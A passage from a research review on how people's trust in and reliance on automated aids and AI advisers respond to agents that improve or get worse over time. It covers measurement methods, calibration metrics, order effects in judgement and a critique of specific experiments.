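The clerk's final rating of the constant agent cannot show which rule she uses. But the two rules lead to very different levels of trust in the improving agent, and only the clerk who follows recent outcomes has noticed that it no longer makes mistakes.

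Repeated ratings of an agent with fixed skills give some evidence of how people weight recent outcomes, because even such an agent has lucky and unlucky runs. If people's ratings follow those runs, they are giving recent outcomes extra weight. But these studies cannot show whether people would change that weighting when they had reason to.

A study that uses an agent with fixed skills also cannot show whether people notice learning, because the agent does not learn. A participant who thinks the agent is getting better is wrong. One item in the Muir and Moray questionnaire has participants rate how far the aid responds "similarly to similar circumstances at different points in time". An invoice agent that sent courier bills to the wrong budget in March and the right one in April would score lower on this item because it had learned.

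The same questionnaire asks how much faith people have that the aid will cope with other situations in the future. If an agent's skill is constant, the best forecast of its skill on the same task is the best estimate of its present skill, so a person can make that forecast without thinking about the future. To test forecasting, researchers need an agent whose skill changes, so that they can distinguish people who expect the change to continue from people who expect it to level off.

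Some experiments vary skill over time, including a ball-catching study with partners that improve or get worse. But in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice and concluded that there is too little research on how reliance develops over time.

### Asking people how much they trust an agent

Early studies of trust in automation mostly used surveys before or after the experiment, according to *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024). The most popular published questionnaire is the checklist by Jian and colleagues, whose 12 items cover, for instance, whether the system is reliable or deceptive. Kohn and colleagues report that critics have found it biased toward positive answers and less sensitive than other measures. Long questionnaires can cover several components of trust, but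 researchers usually give them at the end of a block or of the whole task, so participants have to rely on memory. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that a single overall rating also can't show whether trust is calibrated until someone compares it with what the system can do.

A slider that participants move after every trial records how their trust changes over time. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), for example, participants rated their trust at every intersection of an automated drive. The ratings differed so much between people that the paper recommends customised models instead of one general model. In a simpler version, participants report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Both methods interrupt the task, and a single number doesn't show whether a person has changed her mind about the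 agent's ability or about something else, such as how well she understands it.

Participants can also choose when to rate their trust. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) had 65 students direct a simulated robot arm that sorted coloured blocks on a space station. One of the robot's two algorithms always placed the blocks correctly, and the other misplaced half of them. Participants could move a trust slider whenever they liked, and it stayed where they left it. They moved it during 556 of 2,061 grasps, mostly near the end of a four-grasp trial. When they did, they raised it by 16 points on average for the accurate algorithm and lowered it by 15 for the other.

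These ratings interrupt people less, but a slider that hasn't moved is hard to interpret. During the other 1,505 grasps, participants' trust may have stayed the same, or they may have been too busy watching the blocks to move the slider. The problem could be worse with an agent that improves slowly, because no single success would be surprising enough to make anyone move it.

### Recording what people do with advice

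Researchers can count how often people accept an agent's advice instead of asking them about trust. But this count also includes cases where people would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on a task with two possible answers and ignores the agent. If the agent is right half the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 50% of trials. If the agent improves until it is always right, they will agree on 80%, even though the person still ignores its advice.

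For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, see the advice, and then answer again. Researchers can then count only the cases where the advice could have made a difference. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the agent's answer when their first answer was wrong and the agent was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the agent was wrong.

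These measures distinguish good judgement from agreement, but they become less precise as an agent improves. If the clerk's first answers are right on 80% of 40 invoices and the agent is right on half of them, she will be right and the agent wrong on about 16, and these test whether she resists bad advice. If the agent is right 95% of the time, there will be fewer than two such invoices. A researcher would know least about her resistance to bad advice when the agent was good enough to make her careless. The clerk also normally sees the agent's proposal before she forms an opinion, so her ordinary work provides no first answer to compare with her final one.

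For numerical judgements, researchers can calculate the weight a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the clerk expects an order to cost £400, the agent estimates £600 and she settles on £450, the weight she gives its advice is 0.25. This measure is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate. Whether she was wise to move depends on how accurate she and the agent are, which the weight does not show. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is her error variance divided by the sum of both error variances. When the agent's typical error is twice hers, the best weight is 0.2. If the agent improves until its typical error is half hers, the best weight rises to 0.8. A constant weight of 0.25 would be about right at first but far too low later.

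### Confidence in one's own ability

Lee and See observe that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. An older rule from Lee and Moray's work is that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves, and take manual control when the reverse is true. Suppose the clerk's confidence in her own budget choices is 80 out of 100, and her trust in the agent rises from 55 to 75. By this rule, she will keep choosing budgets herself. A researcher who looked only at her trust would wrongly expect her to use the agent more.

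Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. If the clerk gets better at coding invoices through practice, she may use the agent less even though the agent and her opinion of it have not changed. Kohn and colleagues add that operators dislike switching between manual and automatic control, so her behaviour may lag behind her opinion.

The rule describes what people do, and it leads to good decisions only if both judgements are accurate. A clerk who overrates her own coding will ignore an agent whose skill she has judged correctly, and teaching her more about the agent won't help much. Yang and colleagues also argue that researchers should not treat the two judgements as independent, because people gave an aid extra credit for being right when they themselves had been wrong. Experiments with learning agents therefore need to measure both repeatedly. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues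 include self-confidence for this purpose in their study of changing automation, *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*.

### Calibration against a moving target

The simplest measure of calibration is the gap between trust and reliability. Suppose a clerk's trust stays at 60 while the agent's reliability rises from 50% to 100% over six weeks.

| Week | Reliability | Trust | Trust minus reliability |
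|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | −30 |
| 6 | 100 | 60 | −40 |

The mean signed gap is −15, which suggests that she trusts the agent somewhat too little. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each error, is 18.3. You can't tell from either figure that she trusted the agent too much in the first week and far too little by the last. If the agent had declined from 100% to 50%, both averages would be the same, but she would finish the six weeks trusting it too much.

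A colleague whose trust was always 15 points below the agent's reliability would also have a mean signed gap of −15. Her mean absolute gap would be 15, not much better than the first clerk's, yet her trust would have risen with every improvement in the agent. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the gap at each stage and the change in trust per point of change in reliability, which is zero for the first clerk and one for the colleague.

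A shrinking gap between trust and trustworthiness can also be misleading. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that logs the signed gap between a person's trust and an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness at every step. One participant started with trust of 0.658 in a machine rated 0.925, a gap of −0.267. When the machine's rating fell to 0.730, the gap shrank to −0.072, but only because the machine had got worse; her trust had not changed. At the next step, her trust rose to 0.876 while the machine's rating stayed the same, so she trusted it too much by 0.146. This is one session from a small trial with 144 logged steps, but people in the trial generally responded little when the machine deteriorated.

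All these subtractions assume that trust and reliability share a scale. They may not when trust is measured on a slider from no trust to complete trust, since someone who marks 60 may not mean that the agent is right 60% of the time. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by using ratio scales for trust, reliance and system capability. Li and Steyvers avoided the problem by comparing two proportions. They grouped an AI's answers by its stated confidence, compared how often the AI was right in each group with how often participants judged it to be right, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

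Estimating a proportion takes many trials, however, and a learning agent may change before the user has seen enough of them. An agent that is 70% reliable will often get anywhere from five to nine of ten invoices right, so ten invoices are too few to detect a rise of ten percentage points. By the time the clerk has seen a hundred, the agent may have changed again. An experimenter who sets the agent's reliability in advance doesn't have this problem, because she already knows it.

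### Measuring calibration by lost rewards

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure calibration without asking anyone about trust. Each decision earns a reward, and the calibration distance is the total reward that the best possible decisions would have earned minus the total that the team's decisions did earn:

calibration distance = Σ best possible reward − Σ reward obtained

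They tested the measure on 8,619 diagnoses by 21 endoscopists with advice from an AI. Each correct diagnosis earned a point and each incorrect one lost a point. The doctors' final diagnoses earned 5,979 points, so the distance from a perfect score was 2,640. The AI's diagnoses alone would have earned 6,303, which means the doctors sometimes rejected good advice.

Henrique and Santos also tried to reduce the distance with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which choice works best in each situation. For each case, it estimated the best answer and marked the human's and the AI's opinions as trustworthy if they matched it. The most successful version cut the distance to about 761. They calculated this from old data and did not show the marks to any doctors, so nobody yet knows whether doctors would follow them.

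The measure assumes that someone learns the right answer, and the bandit needs that answer immediately and accurately after every decision. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that this is not possible in many settings. The clerk, for example, could calculate her distance only from the month-end accounts. Henrique and Santos also treat reliance as trust, so they cannot distinguish a person who distrusts the AI from one who is confident in her own answer.

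More seriously, the distance depends on the agent's skill as well as the person's judgement. If the clerk exercises no judgement, accepts every proposal and earns a point for each correct budget, her distance over 40 invoices is 18 when the agent is right 55% of the time and 4 when it is right 90% of the time. Henrique and Santos describe the measure as independent of individual agents' performance, but with right-or-wrong answers like these it amounts to a count of errors. It can track a team's results while an agent learns, but not whether the person noticed the learning. Henrique and Santos shuffled the order of the trials, so their own tests don't address this either.

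### Why researchers hold skill constant

Fixed-skill designs are still useful because they make it easier to identify causes. If researchers assign people at random to aids that are right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, they can attribute a difference in average trust between the groups to reliability. If a single aid improves during an experiment, participants are also gaining practice, getting tired and getting used to the screen, and any of these changes could affect how much they rely on it.

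The best test of whether people track an agent's improvement therefore includes an agent whose accuracy stays constant. One group could work with an agent whose accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, another with one that falls from 100% to 50%, and a third with one that stays at 75%. All three agents would get the same number of trials right, so differences in trust would come from the timing of the errors. Without the constant group, researchers could not tell whether a difference arose because the improving agent gained trust or because the worsening one lost it.

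Constant reliability also makes studies easier to compare. Yang and colleagues chose their reliability levels using a meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon (2007), which found that automation may harm performance when its reliability is below about 70%. Researchers would have struggled to estimate this threshold if each aid's skill had changed during the study. Many deployed systems also keep the same parameters between updates, so results from agents with fixed skills can apply to them for weeks or months at a time.

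Some criticisms of these experiments concern their realism. Raees and Papangelis report that seven of the 22 studies they reviewed used simulated AI and that 20 used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. Using a real model would not solve the problem of constant skill, because a real model can also stay the same throughout a study, and a simulated one can be made to improve on a schedule.

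However, if a schedule scatters errors at random and gradually makes them rarer, participants can only track how often they occur. An invoice agent that learns from corrections may stop misplacing courier bills while still getting software licences wrong, and the clerk can see that the errors she corrected are the ones that have disappeared. An experiment on whether people notice learning would need to preserve that pattern.

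## An experiment with partners that improve or get worse

In *How do people incorporate advice from artificial agents when making physical judgments?*, Brockbank, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared artificial partners that got better or worse with partners whose skill stayed constant. They recruited 256 adults online and lost 12 to technical problems, leaving 244. Each person played 96 rounds of a video game in about 25 minutes. In each round, the game launched a ball from a point on a circle, and the player had to place a paddle on the outside of the circle where the ball would land.

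The partner moved first, putting the paddle where it predicted the ball would land. The player either left the paddle there or moved it with the arrow keys. If the player moved it, a grey mark showed the partner's suggestion. The player then launched the ball, watched its path and read a message about whether they had caught it. Players could therefore see how good a suggestion had been even after overruling it.

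This feedback probably made the partner much easier to judge. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an adviser. People matched their reliance to the adviser's record only when they got explicit feedback on the right answers. Without it, an AI model with a record of nothing but errors swayed people just as much as one with a perfect record.

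### How the researchers set each partner's skill

The program drew each suggestion at random from a bell-shaped curve centred on the spot where the ball would land. A wider spread made the partner less accurate. The reliable partner had a spread of about 10 degrees, and Brockbank and colleagues expected its suggestions to lead to a catch about 80% of the time. The unreliable partner had a spread of about 48 degrees and an expected success rate of about 20%. Both rates are consistent with a paddle that can catch a ball up to about 13 degrees from its centre.

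The improving partner started with the same spread as the unreliable one. Its spread narrowed by a fixed amount every 12 rounds until, in the last 12, it matched the reliable partner's. The worsening partner did the opposite. Each person played with only one partner. The reliable partner had 57 players, the unreliable one 67, the improving one 65 and the worsening one 55.

Players would probably correct an unreliable partner more often even if they remembered nothing about it, because more of its suggestions look wrong. To find out whether a partner's record also mattered, Brockbank and colleagues included one critical trial in each block of 12 rounds. On these trials, every partner's suggestion was about 16 degrees off, close to the landing point but far enough away to miss the ball. If players corrected some partners more readily than others on these trials, the size of the error could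 not explain the difference.

### What players did with the suggestions

Players and their partners caught the ball on 55.9% of rounds in the first block and 82.8% in the last, with an average of 73.8% across the game. Players moved the paddle often in all four groups, even with the reliable partner. They also moved it more often as the game went on, including in the two groups whose partner's skill never changed. Brockbank and colleagues think this was most likely because players were getting better at the game. If so, a player who moved the paddle more often may have trusted the partner less or trusted her own aim more. The study had no group that played without a partner, so it can't show how much players would have improved through practice alone.

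*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. In it, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours in a display, saw a machine's recommendation and then estimated again. The recommendations were accurate at first, became less accurate and then improved.

| Phase | Error of first estimate | Error of recommendation | Error of second estimate | Weight given to recommendation |
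|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Less accurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

People gave the machine less weight in the last phase than in the first, although its recommendations were equally accurate. Their own first estimates had improved, so they needed its help slightly less. But their second estimates had got worse, which suggests that their trust had fallen further than their improvement justified. On a fifth of the trials, Love and colleagues also asked for a second estimate without a recommendation, to check whether people improved just by answering twice. The ball game had neither this check nor a measure of unaided performance, because players always saw the partner's suggestion before they acted.

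In all four groups of the ball game, players' final placements erred, on average, toward the partner's suggestion. Brockbank and colleagues conclude that players combined the suggestion with their own judgement. The game's controls may explain part of this bias, because the paddle started at the suggested position and a player who knew exactly where the ball would land could stop moving it as soon as it covered that spot. On a critical trial, a shift of about 3 degrees would have been enough. However, when players with an unreliable or improving partner intervened on those trials, they moved the paddle close to the full 16 degrees.

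The critical trials provide the best evidence that the partner's record mattered. Players corrected the reliable partner less often than the unreliable or improving one, and moved the paddle less when they did. Players with a worsening partner made smaller corrections than players with an unreliable one. Since the suggestions were equally far off, these differences must have come from earlier rounds. Players had probably formed an opinion of their partner, but practice could also explain the differences. Players with a poor partner had to find the landing point themselves more often, which may have made them better at spotting a 16-degree miss.

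The 16-degree correction that Brockbank and colleagues treat as optimal is optimal only for someone who knows where the ball will land. Suppose a player's own guesses are typically 15 degrees off, and her errors are independent of the partner's. She should then give the reliable partner a weight of about 0.69 and the unreliable one about 0.09, according to the formula for weighting advice by error variance. On an average critical trial, this means moving the reliable partner's paddle only about 5 degrees and the unreliable partner's about 15. Smaller corrections to a reliable partner can therefore be good judgement, even on a round when the partner is wrong.

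The researchers would have needed each player's own guess, made before the suggestion appeared, to tell whether players deferred by the right amount. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, collected such guesses from 89 people, who judged the direction of moving dots with seven artificial advisers. For each trial, they calculated the best final answer a person could have given with the information available. People adapted to the different advisers but gave their own judgements too much weight, even when told how good they and the adviser were. Their final answers were furthest from the best possible ones when they had the better advisers.

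### Whether early rounds counted for more

On the critical trials, players treated the improving partner much like the unreliable one and the worsening partner more like the reliable one. Yet these two partners had gone through the same levels of skill in opposite orders. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that players may have given more weight to earlier rounds, but say this needs further work to confirm. The asymmetry itself is also uncertain, because they describe it as a pattern in their graphs and list no significant difference between the improving and worsening partners.

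If the asymmetry is real, players could have produced it while weighting every round equally. Suppose, for simplicity, that the partner's success rate moves between 80% and 20% in equal steps over the eight blocks. A player who keeps a plain running average of the partner's results would then have the following estimates.

| Block | Worsening partner: success in block | Running average | Improving partner: success in block | Running average |
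|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 71% | 76% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 63% | 71% | 37% | 29% |
| 4 | 54% | 67% | 46% | 33% |
| 5 | 46% | 63% | 54% | 37% |
| 6 | 37% | 59% | 63% | 41% |
| 7 | 29% | 54% | 71% | 46% |
| 8 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Mean | 50% | 65% | 50% | 35% |

Over the whole game, the player's estimate averages 65% for the worsening partner and 35% for the improving one. The two estimates start far apart and meet only at the end, so pooling critical trials from all eight blocks would show that she trusted the worsening partner more. If the spread of the suggestions changed in equal steps instead, the averages would be about 56% and 28%, nearly as far apart.

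Evidence from another task counts against such plain averaging. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. After each recommendation, the students learned whether it was right and estimated the chance that the next one would be right. Strickland and colleagues fitted seven learning rules to each student's estimates. In every condition, the rule that weights all outcomes equally fitted best for at most 9% of the students whose data clearly favoured one rule.

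The most successful rule overall combined two error-correction rules, one slow and one fast. It normally used the slow estimate but switched to the fast one when the two differed by more than a threshold. The average learning rate for the slow rule was between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the condition. Error correction this slow can also favour the worsening partner, because it responds to a change only after many rounds. The next table shows how many percentage points higher the player's estimate is for the worsening partner than for the improving one. It uses the same simplified success rates and assumes that she begins with the same expectation of both partners.

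| Rule | Mean over the eight blocks | After the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Plain running average | +30 | 0 |
| Error correction, k = 0.03 | +8 | −27 |
| Error correction, k = 0.2 | +1 | −59 |

None of these rules gives early rounds extra weight, but all three favour the worsening partner on average. Their predictions differ much more after the last block, when a player who used a running average would rate both partners equally and one who followed recent outcomes would prefer the improving partner. A player who gave early rounds more weight would still prefer the worsening one. The last critical trials could therefore distinguish these explanations, but an average over all eight cannot.

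Pooling the critical trials also makes it unclear how closely players tracked changes in their partner's competence as they happened. Brockbank and colleagues conclude that players' estimates were sensitive to changes in competence over time, and intervention rates did change differently across the four groups during the game. But a worsening partner's later suggestions are further off, so even a player with no memory of earlier rounds would correct them more often.

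### Forecasts of the next 96 rounds

After the game, players estimated how often they had intervened and how often they would intervene in another 96 rounds with the same partner. Players with a worsening partner gave different estimates for the past and the future. The future estimates were presumably higher, since Brockbank and colleagues interpret the difference as some degree of forecasting. Players with an improving partner showed no significant difference, and neither did players with a constant partner, who had no reason to expect a change.

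The worsening group's forecasts are hard to explain by plain averaging. A player who weighted all rounds equally would end with an estimate of 50%, the partner's average over the game, and would have no reason to expect more interventions. A player who gave the early rounds extra weight would be too optimistic about the partner. At least some players must have noticed that the partner had become worse than its overall average.

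These results do not establish that people notice decline but miss improvement, because the question was about the player's own behaviour, which also depends on her skill. A player whose aim had improved might expect to intervene more. An improving partner would give her a reason to intervene less, which could cancel this out, while a worsening partner would give her another reason to intervene more. The results from the groups with constant partners give some reason to doubt this explanation, because those players' interventions had also increased during the game, but they did not predict significantly more in future. The researchers could have avoided the problem by asking how many of the partner's next ten suggestions would catch the ball.

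Even the worsening group's answers don't show whether players expected the partner to stay at its latest level or to get still worse, since either expectation would lead them to predict more interventions than before. Players who expected to intervene more did tend to report less trust in the partner, with a correlation of −0.51.

### A schedule in place of learning

The improving partner did not learn from the game, although Brockbank and colleagues describe their partners as agents that learn over time. Its improvement followed a fixed schedule, whatever the player did. Its errors were scattered at random around the landing point, so it did not become good at launches from one side of the circle before the other.

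Brockbank and colleagues suggest that future studies use agents with more structured errors. In basketball, for example, a partner might aim well but not throw hard enough, and people might infer that it has one skill and lacks the other. The team also calls for comparing computational models of how players evaluate a partner and use that evaluation in their own decisions. Neither such a model of the ball-catching data nor a follow-up experiment by the same team appears to have been published.

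## Whether early performance outweighs later performance

Brockbank and colleagues suggested that players in the ball-catching game may have given early rounds extra weight. Social psychologists have studied the same possibility in judgements of people since 1946, when Solomon Asch found that a list of character traits made a better impression if the favourable ones came first. They call extra weight on early evidence a primacy effect, and extra weight on later evidence a recency effect. A clerk who gives extra weight to a learning agent's first week will keep checking it for too long if it has improved, or keep trusting it for too long if it has got worse.

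### Judgements of people

Jones and colleagues (1968) had participants watch someone attempt 30 difficult multiple-choice questions. The person always got 15 right, but the correct answers came mostly early for one group, mostly late for another and in random order for a third. Jones and colleagues expected steady improvement to make the best impression, but the opposite happened, as Smith (2009) describes in *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability*. Participants who had seen early success expected the person to solve more problems in a second series than participants who had seen late success did. They also remembered the person getting more of the first 30 right.

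So participants both misremembered the record and interpreted it differently. Allen and Feldman (1974) found something similar among tutors who watched a pupil answer mathematics questions. When the pupil did well and then badly, most tutors thought the pupil had been successful throughout. When the pupil did badly and then well, many wrongly reported poor performance in the second half. A clerk with a log of the agent's results could at least correct her memory of how many it got right.

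Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment four times to rule out other explanations. They filmed the person, in case he or she had behaved differently when improving, and in one version they stopped asking participants to attempt the problems themselves. The primacy effect remained. McAndrew (1981) gave participants 30 written answers to mark from a fictional student. Participants still thought the student more intelligent if the correct answers came first.

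Jones and colleagues proposed that people decide quickly how able someone is and then attribute later changes in performance to luck or motivation. This is reasonable for a person answering questions from what he already knows, since his ability is unlikely to improve much between question 1 and question 30. It suits software less well, because an agent that processes invoices does not get bored. A clerk who excuses its recent errors as an off day is probably overlooking a change in the agent or in the invoices.

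Jones and Welsh (1971) thought that primacy depended on this kind of task. They showed participants a strategy game in which one student lost steadily at first, played evenly with his opponent in the middle and drew level by the end, while his opponent did the reverse. This time participants gave more weight to the later evidence and judged the student who had improved to be smarter. Jones and Welsh suggested that players can learn a strategy game, so late success looks like evidence of ability. If they are right, people may judge an improving agent more favourably when the task looks learnable, even if nobody has told them that the agent learns.

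Cooper, Lowe and Baron (1976), in *Pattern of past performance and expected future performance*, also reported a reversal of the primacy effect in people's expectations of future performance. Jones and colleagues had found primacy in the same kind of prediction, so asking about the future does not by itself explain the reversal.

Later performance can change how people remember earlier performance. *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* describes an experiment in which 183 people watched an average lecture followed by two good ones or two poor ones. When they rated the lectures after a delay, their ratings of the average lecture shifted toward the quality of the later two. If the clerk's manager asks her in December how the agent performed in March, her answer may partly reflect how it performed in November.

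### One judgement at the end or many along the way

Researchers noticed early on that order effects depend on when people give their opinion. *Number averaging behavior* cites Hendrick and Costantini's conclusion that primacy is generally to be expected only when people make one final evaluation. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) turned this idea into a model of how beliefs change. A person starts with a belief, called an anchor, and adjusts it:

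new belief = old belief + w × (value of the new evidence − reference point)

Here w is the weight she gives the new evidence. If the reference point is her current belief, this is the error-correction rule again, with w in place of k. Hogarth and Einhorn added a distinction between two ways of applying it. Someone who judges step by step adjusts her belief after every item, while someone who judges only at the end anchors on the first item and adjusts once, toward the average of everything that followed.

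Suppose that she watches eight attempts, scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and that w is 0.5.

| Order of attempts | Judging once at the end | Judging step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Four successes, then four failures | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Four failures, then four successes | 0.29 | 0.94 |

Both columns use the same evidence and the same weight. In the end-of-sequence column, the first attempt has half the influence and the other seven share the rest, which produces primacy. In the step-by-step column, each new attempt has half the influence when it arrives and reduces the influence of all earlier attempts, which produces recency.

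Hogarth and Einhorn classified 76 earlier experiments. Of the 54 that asked for one judgement at the end, 34 found primacy, 15 found recency and 5 found neither. Of the 22 that asked for step-by-step judgements, 20 found recency and 2 found primacy. The model was based on these experiments, so they are not an independent test of it. Hogarth and Einhorn explained most of the 15 recency results in the first group by suggesting that people had updated their opinions step by step without being asked to. That may be true, but the explanation makes the model difficult to refute unless researchers can find out how people processed the evidence.

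They also predicted that long series, which in their collection meant 17 items or more, would push judgements toward primacy, because each new item adds little to what a person has already seen and the person gets tired. Someone who works with an agent every day can reach that length quickly. A clerk, for example, may see 17 invoices in a morning.

Sports scientists have tested the model on judgements of ability. Greenlees and colleagues (2007) showed footballers, coaches and people who did not play eight clips of a player controlling and passing a ball. Half saw the successful clips first, and half saw them last. The player earned higher ratings when the successes came first, whether viewers judged him once or after every clip, and the effect was as strong among experienced viewers as among the others. The step-by-step condition was a weak test, because viewers gave only one overall rating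 after each clip and did not rate the player on all five qualities until the end.

Smith improved the procedure and used ultimate frisbee, a team sport in which players pass a flying disc. Experienced players watched someone catch and throw, again with the successes first or last. When they judged once at the end, early clips counted for more. When they judged step by step, this primacy effect disappeared, but the recency effect that the model predicts did not appear. Another group, who waited between clips without rating them, still showed primacy, so the ratings had removed the effect, not the pauses.

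Smith's later experiments fit the model less well. Hogarth and Einhorn's reasoning implies that people who enjoy thinking hard should examine each item as it comes and show less primacy, but Smith found primacy only among the people most motivated to think. Making viewers accountable for their ratings did not remove it. Whether viewers believed that ability is fixed or can be developed made no difference either, which is some evidence against Jones and Welsh's explanation of their strategy game results. An unrelated task halfway through the clips produced recency instead.

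Removing the primacy effect would help a clerk appraise an agent that is learning, but it would not solve the problem, because giving every invoice equal weight still underrates an agent that has improved.

### The Dalhousie experiments

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada have run three closely related studies of an automated aid whose reliability changes. In each, people decided whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange, with a recommendation from the aid, and repeatedly rated their trust. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another.

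In the study by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust fell in both groups. People with more self-confidence changed their trust more as the aid's reliability changed. Trust rose in another group, whose aid started at 70% and improved.

People's accuracy on the task followed the aid's reliability in both original groups. Rittenberg and colleagues rightly took this as a sign that people were still using the aid, but it doesn't show that people used an improving aid more. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time unaided and follows the aid in a random half of the cases where they disagree. If the person's errors and the aid's are independent, the person's accuracy will rise from 60% to 85% as the aid's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, without any change in how the person treats the aid.

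Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, therefore measured reliance directly. They recruited 139 people online and excluded those whose own answers were so inaccurate that they were probably not trying, which left 40 in each group. The images contained the two colours in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants first practised on 25 images without the aid. Then, in six blocks of 50 trials, they gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. The aid's reliability changed by ten percentage points between blocks. Participants never learned which answers were right. Reliance was the share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer.

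Trust stayed flat in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. Reliance rose by an estimated 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by 3 with the worsening one. Neither trend alone was statistically significant (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05), but the difference between them was (p < 0.001). Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance followed the aid's reliability but trust did not. Over the whole experiment, reliance rose by an estimated 10 points or so with the improving aid and fell by about 15 with the worsening one, while the aid's reliability changed by 50 points.

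Participants could have produced even this modest change without noticing anything about the aid. The same person, whose own answers are right 70% of the time, is wrong in 30% of her disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, and in all of her disagreements with a perfect aid. People are often less sure of answers that turn out to be wrong. If she switches to the aid's answer in 60% of the disagreements in which she is wrong and 40% of those in which she is right, her measured reliance will rise from 46% to 60% as the aid improves, though she is only following her own doubts about each image and has learned nothing about the aid. Holland and colleagues could check this by separating the disagreements in which the participant's first answer was right from those in which it was wrong.

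### When people received feedback

Participants without feedback had little chance to discover how good the aid was, because they could notice only how often it agreed with them. For someone who is right 70% of the time, agreement would rise from 50% to 70% over 300 trials, which is less than half the change in the aid's reliability.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the right answer after every trial. Contrary to the paper's prediction, trust did not follow the aid's reliability. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with the unreliable one, and neither group's trust changed significantly. By the last block of trials, people whose aid was perfect still trusted it less than people whose aid did no better than chance.

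That would be a striking case of a lasting first impression, but there is a problem with the statistics. Holland and Neyedli report the difference between the groups as F(1, 452) = 28.1. The second number in the brackets reflects how many independent observations the test assumes, and with 80 people in two groups it should be about 78. The reported 452 is close to 480, the number of scores 80 people would provide over six blocks, so Holland and Neyedli probably treated each person's six scores as if they came from six different people.

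This mistake would affect the two main findings in opposite ways. One person's ratings tend to be alike, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence for a difference between the groups. In the worst case, where each person's six scores were identical, the correct F value would be about a sixth of the reported one, or 4.7. With 78 denominator degrees of freedom, that gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is still significant but much weaker evidence than the reported p < 0.001.

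The finding that trust did not change over time could be less secure. An analysis that ignores which scores belong to the same person treats lasting differences between people as noise, which makes a moderate change within each person harder to detect. People's trust may therefore have followed the aid's reliability to some extent without the test detecting it. A reanalysis with a separate baseline for each participant would settle the question.

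| Study | Feedback on each trial | When people saw the advice | Trust in the improving aid | Trust in the worsening aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Before answering | Fell | Fell |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Between two answers | Flat | Flat |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Before answering | Flat and lower | Flat and higher |

These are separate experiments, so comparing them is less reliable than randomly assigning people to receive feedback or not. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, since trust no longer fell. But trust was also flat without feedback in the 2024 experiment by Holland and colleagues, where people gave an answer before seeing the advice. They think committing to an answer first may have changed how people saw the advice.

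### Experiments in which trust followed performance

In other tasks, people's trust has responded more to changes in performance. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues (2012) in which people drove a remote-controlled car and chose how much of the driving to leave to it. When the car became less reliable, they gave it less autonomy, and their average trust was lower. It is easier to see that a car is going the wrong way than to tell that a recommendation about a nearly even mixture of blue and orange is wrong.

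Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd circles alongside automated searchers. A searcher reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it passed over. Each kind of searcher had its own colour, but people had to work out what the colours meant. After each of 63 trials, people learned the true total and rated their trust. One group saw the three searchers in quick succession, while the other worked with each for 21 trials. In both groups, average trust was more than twice as high for the best searcher as for the worst, on a scale from each person's lowest rating to their highest.

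The researchers then tried to predict the average rating on each trial. Predictions based only on which searcher people had worked with had a typical error of 0.097 for the group that saw the searchers in quick succession and 0.062 for the other group. Adding information about previous trials reduced these errors to 0.067 and 0.048. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that a recency bias may be involved, but the reduction is weak evidence for it, because ratings that drifted for any reason, including boredom, would also be easier to predict from the ratings just before them. The searchers also didn't improve or get worse. The experiment shows that people can distinguish good agents from bad ones, which is easier than noticing that one agent has changed.

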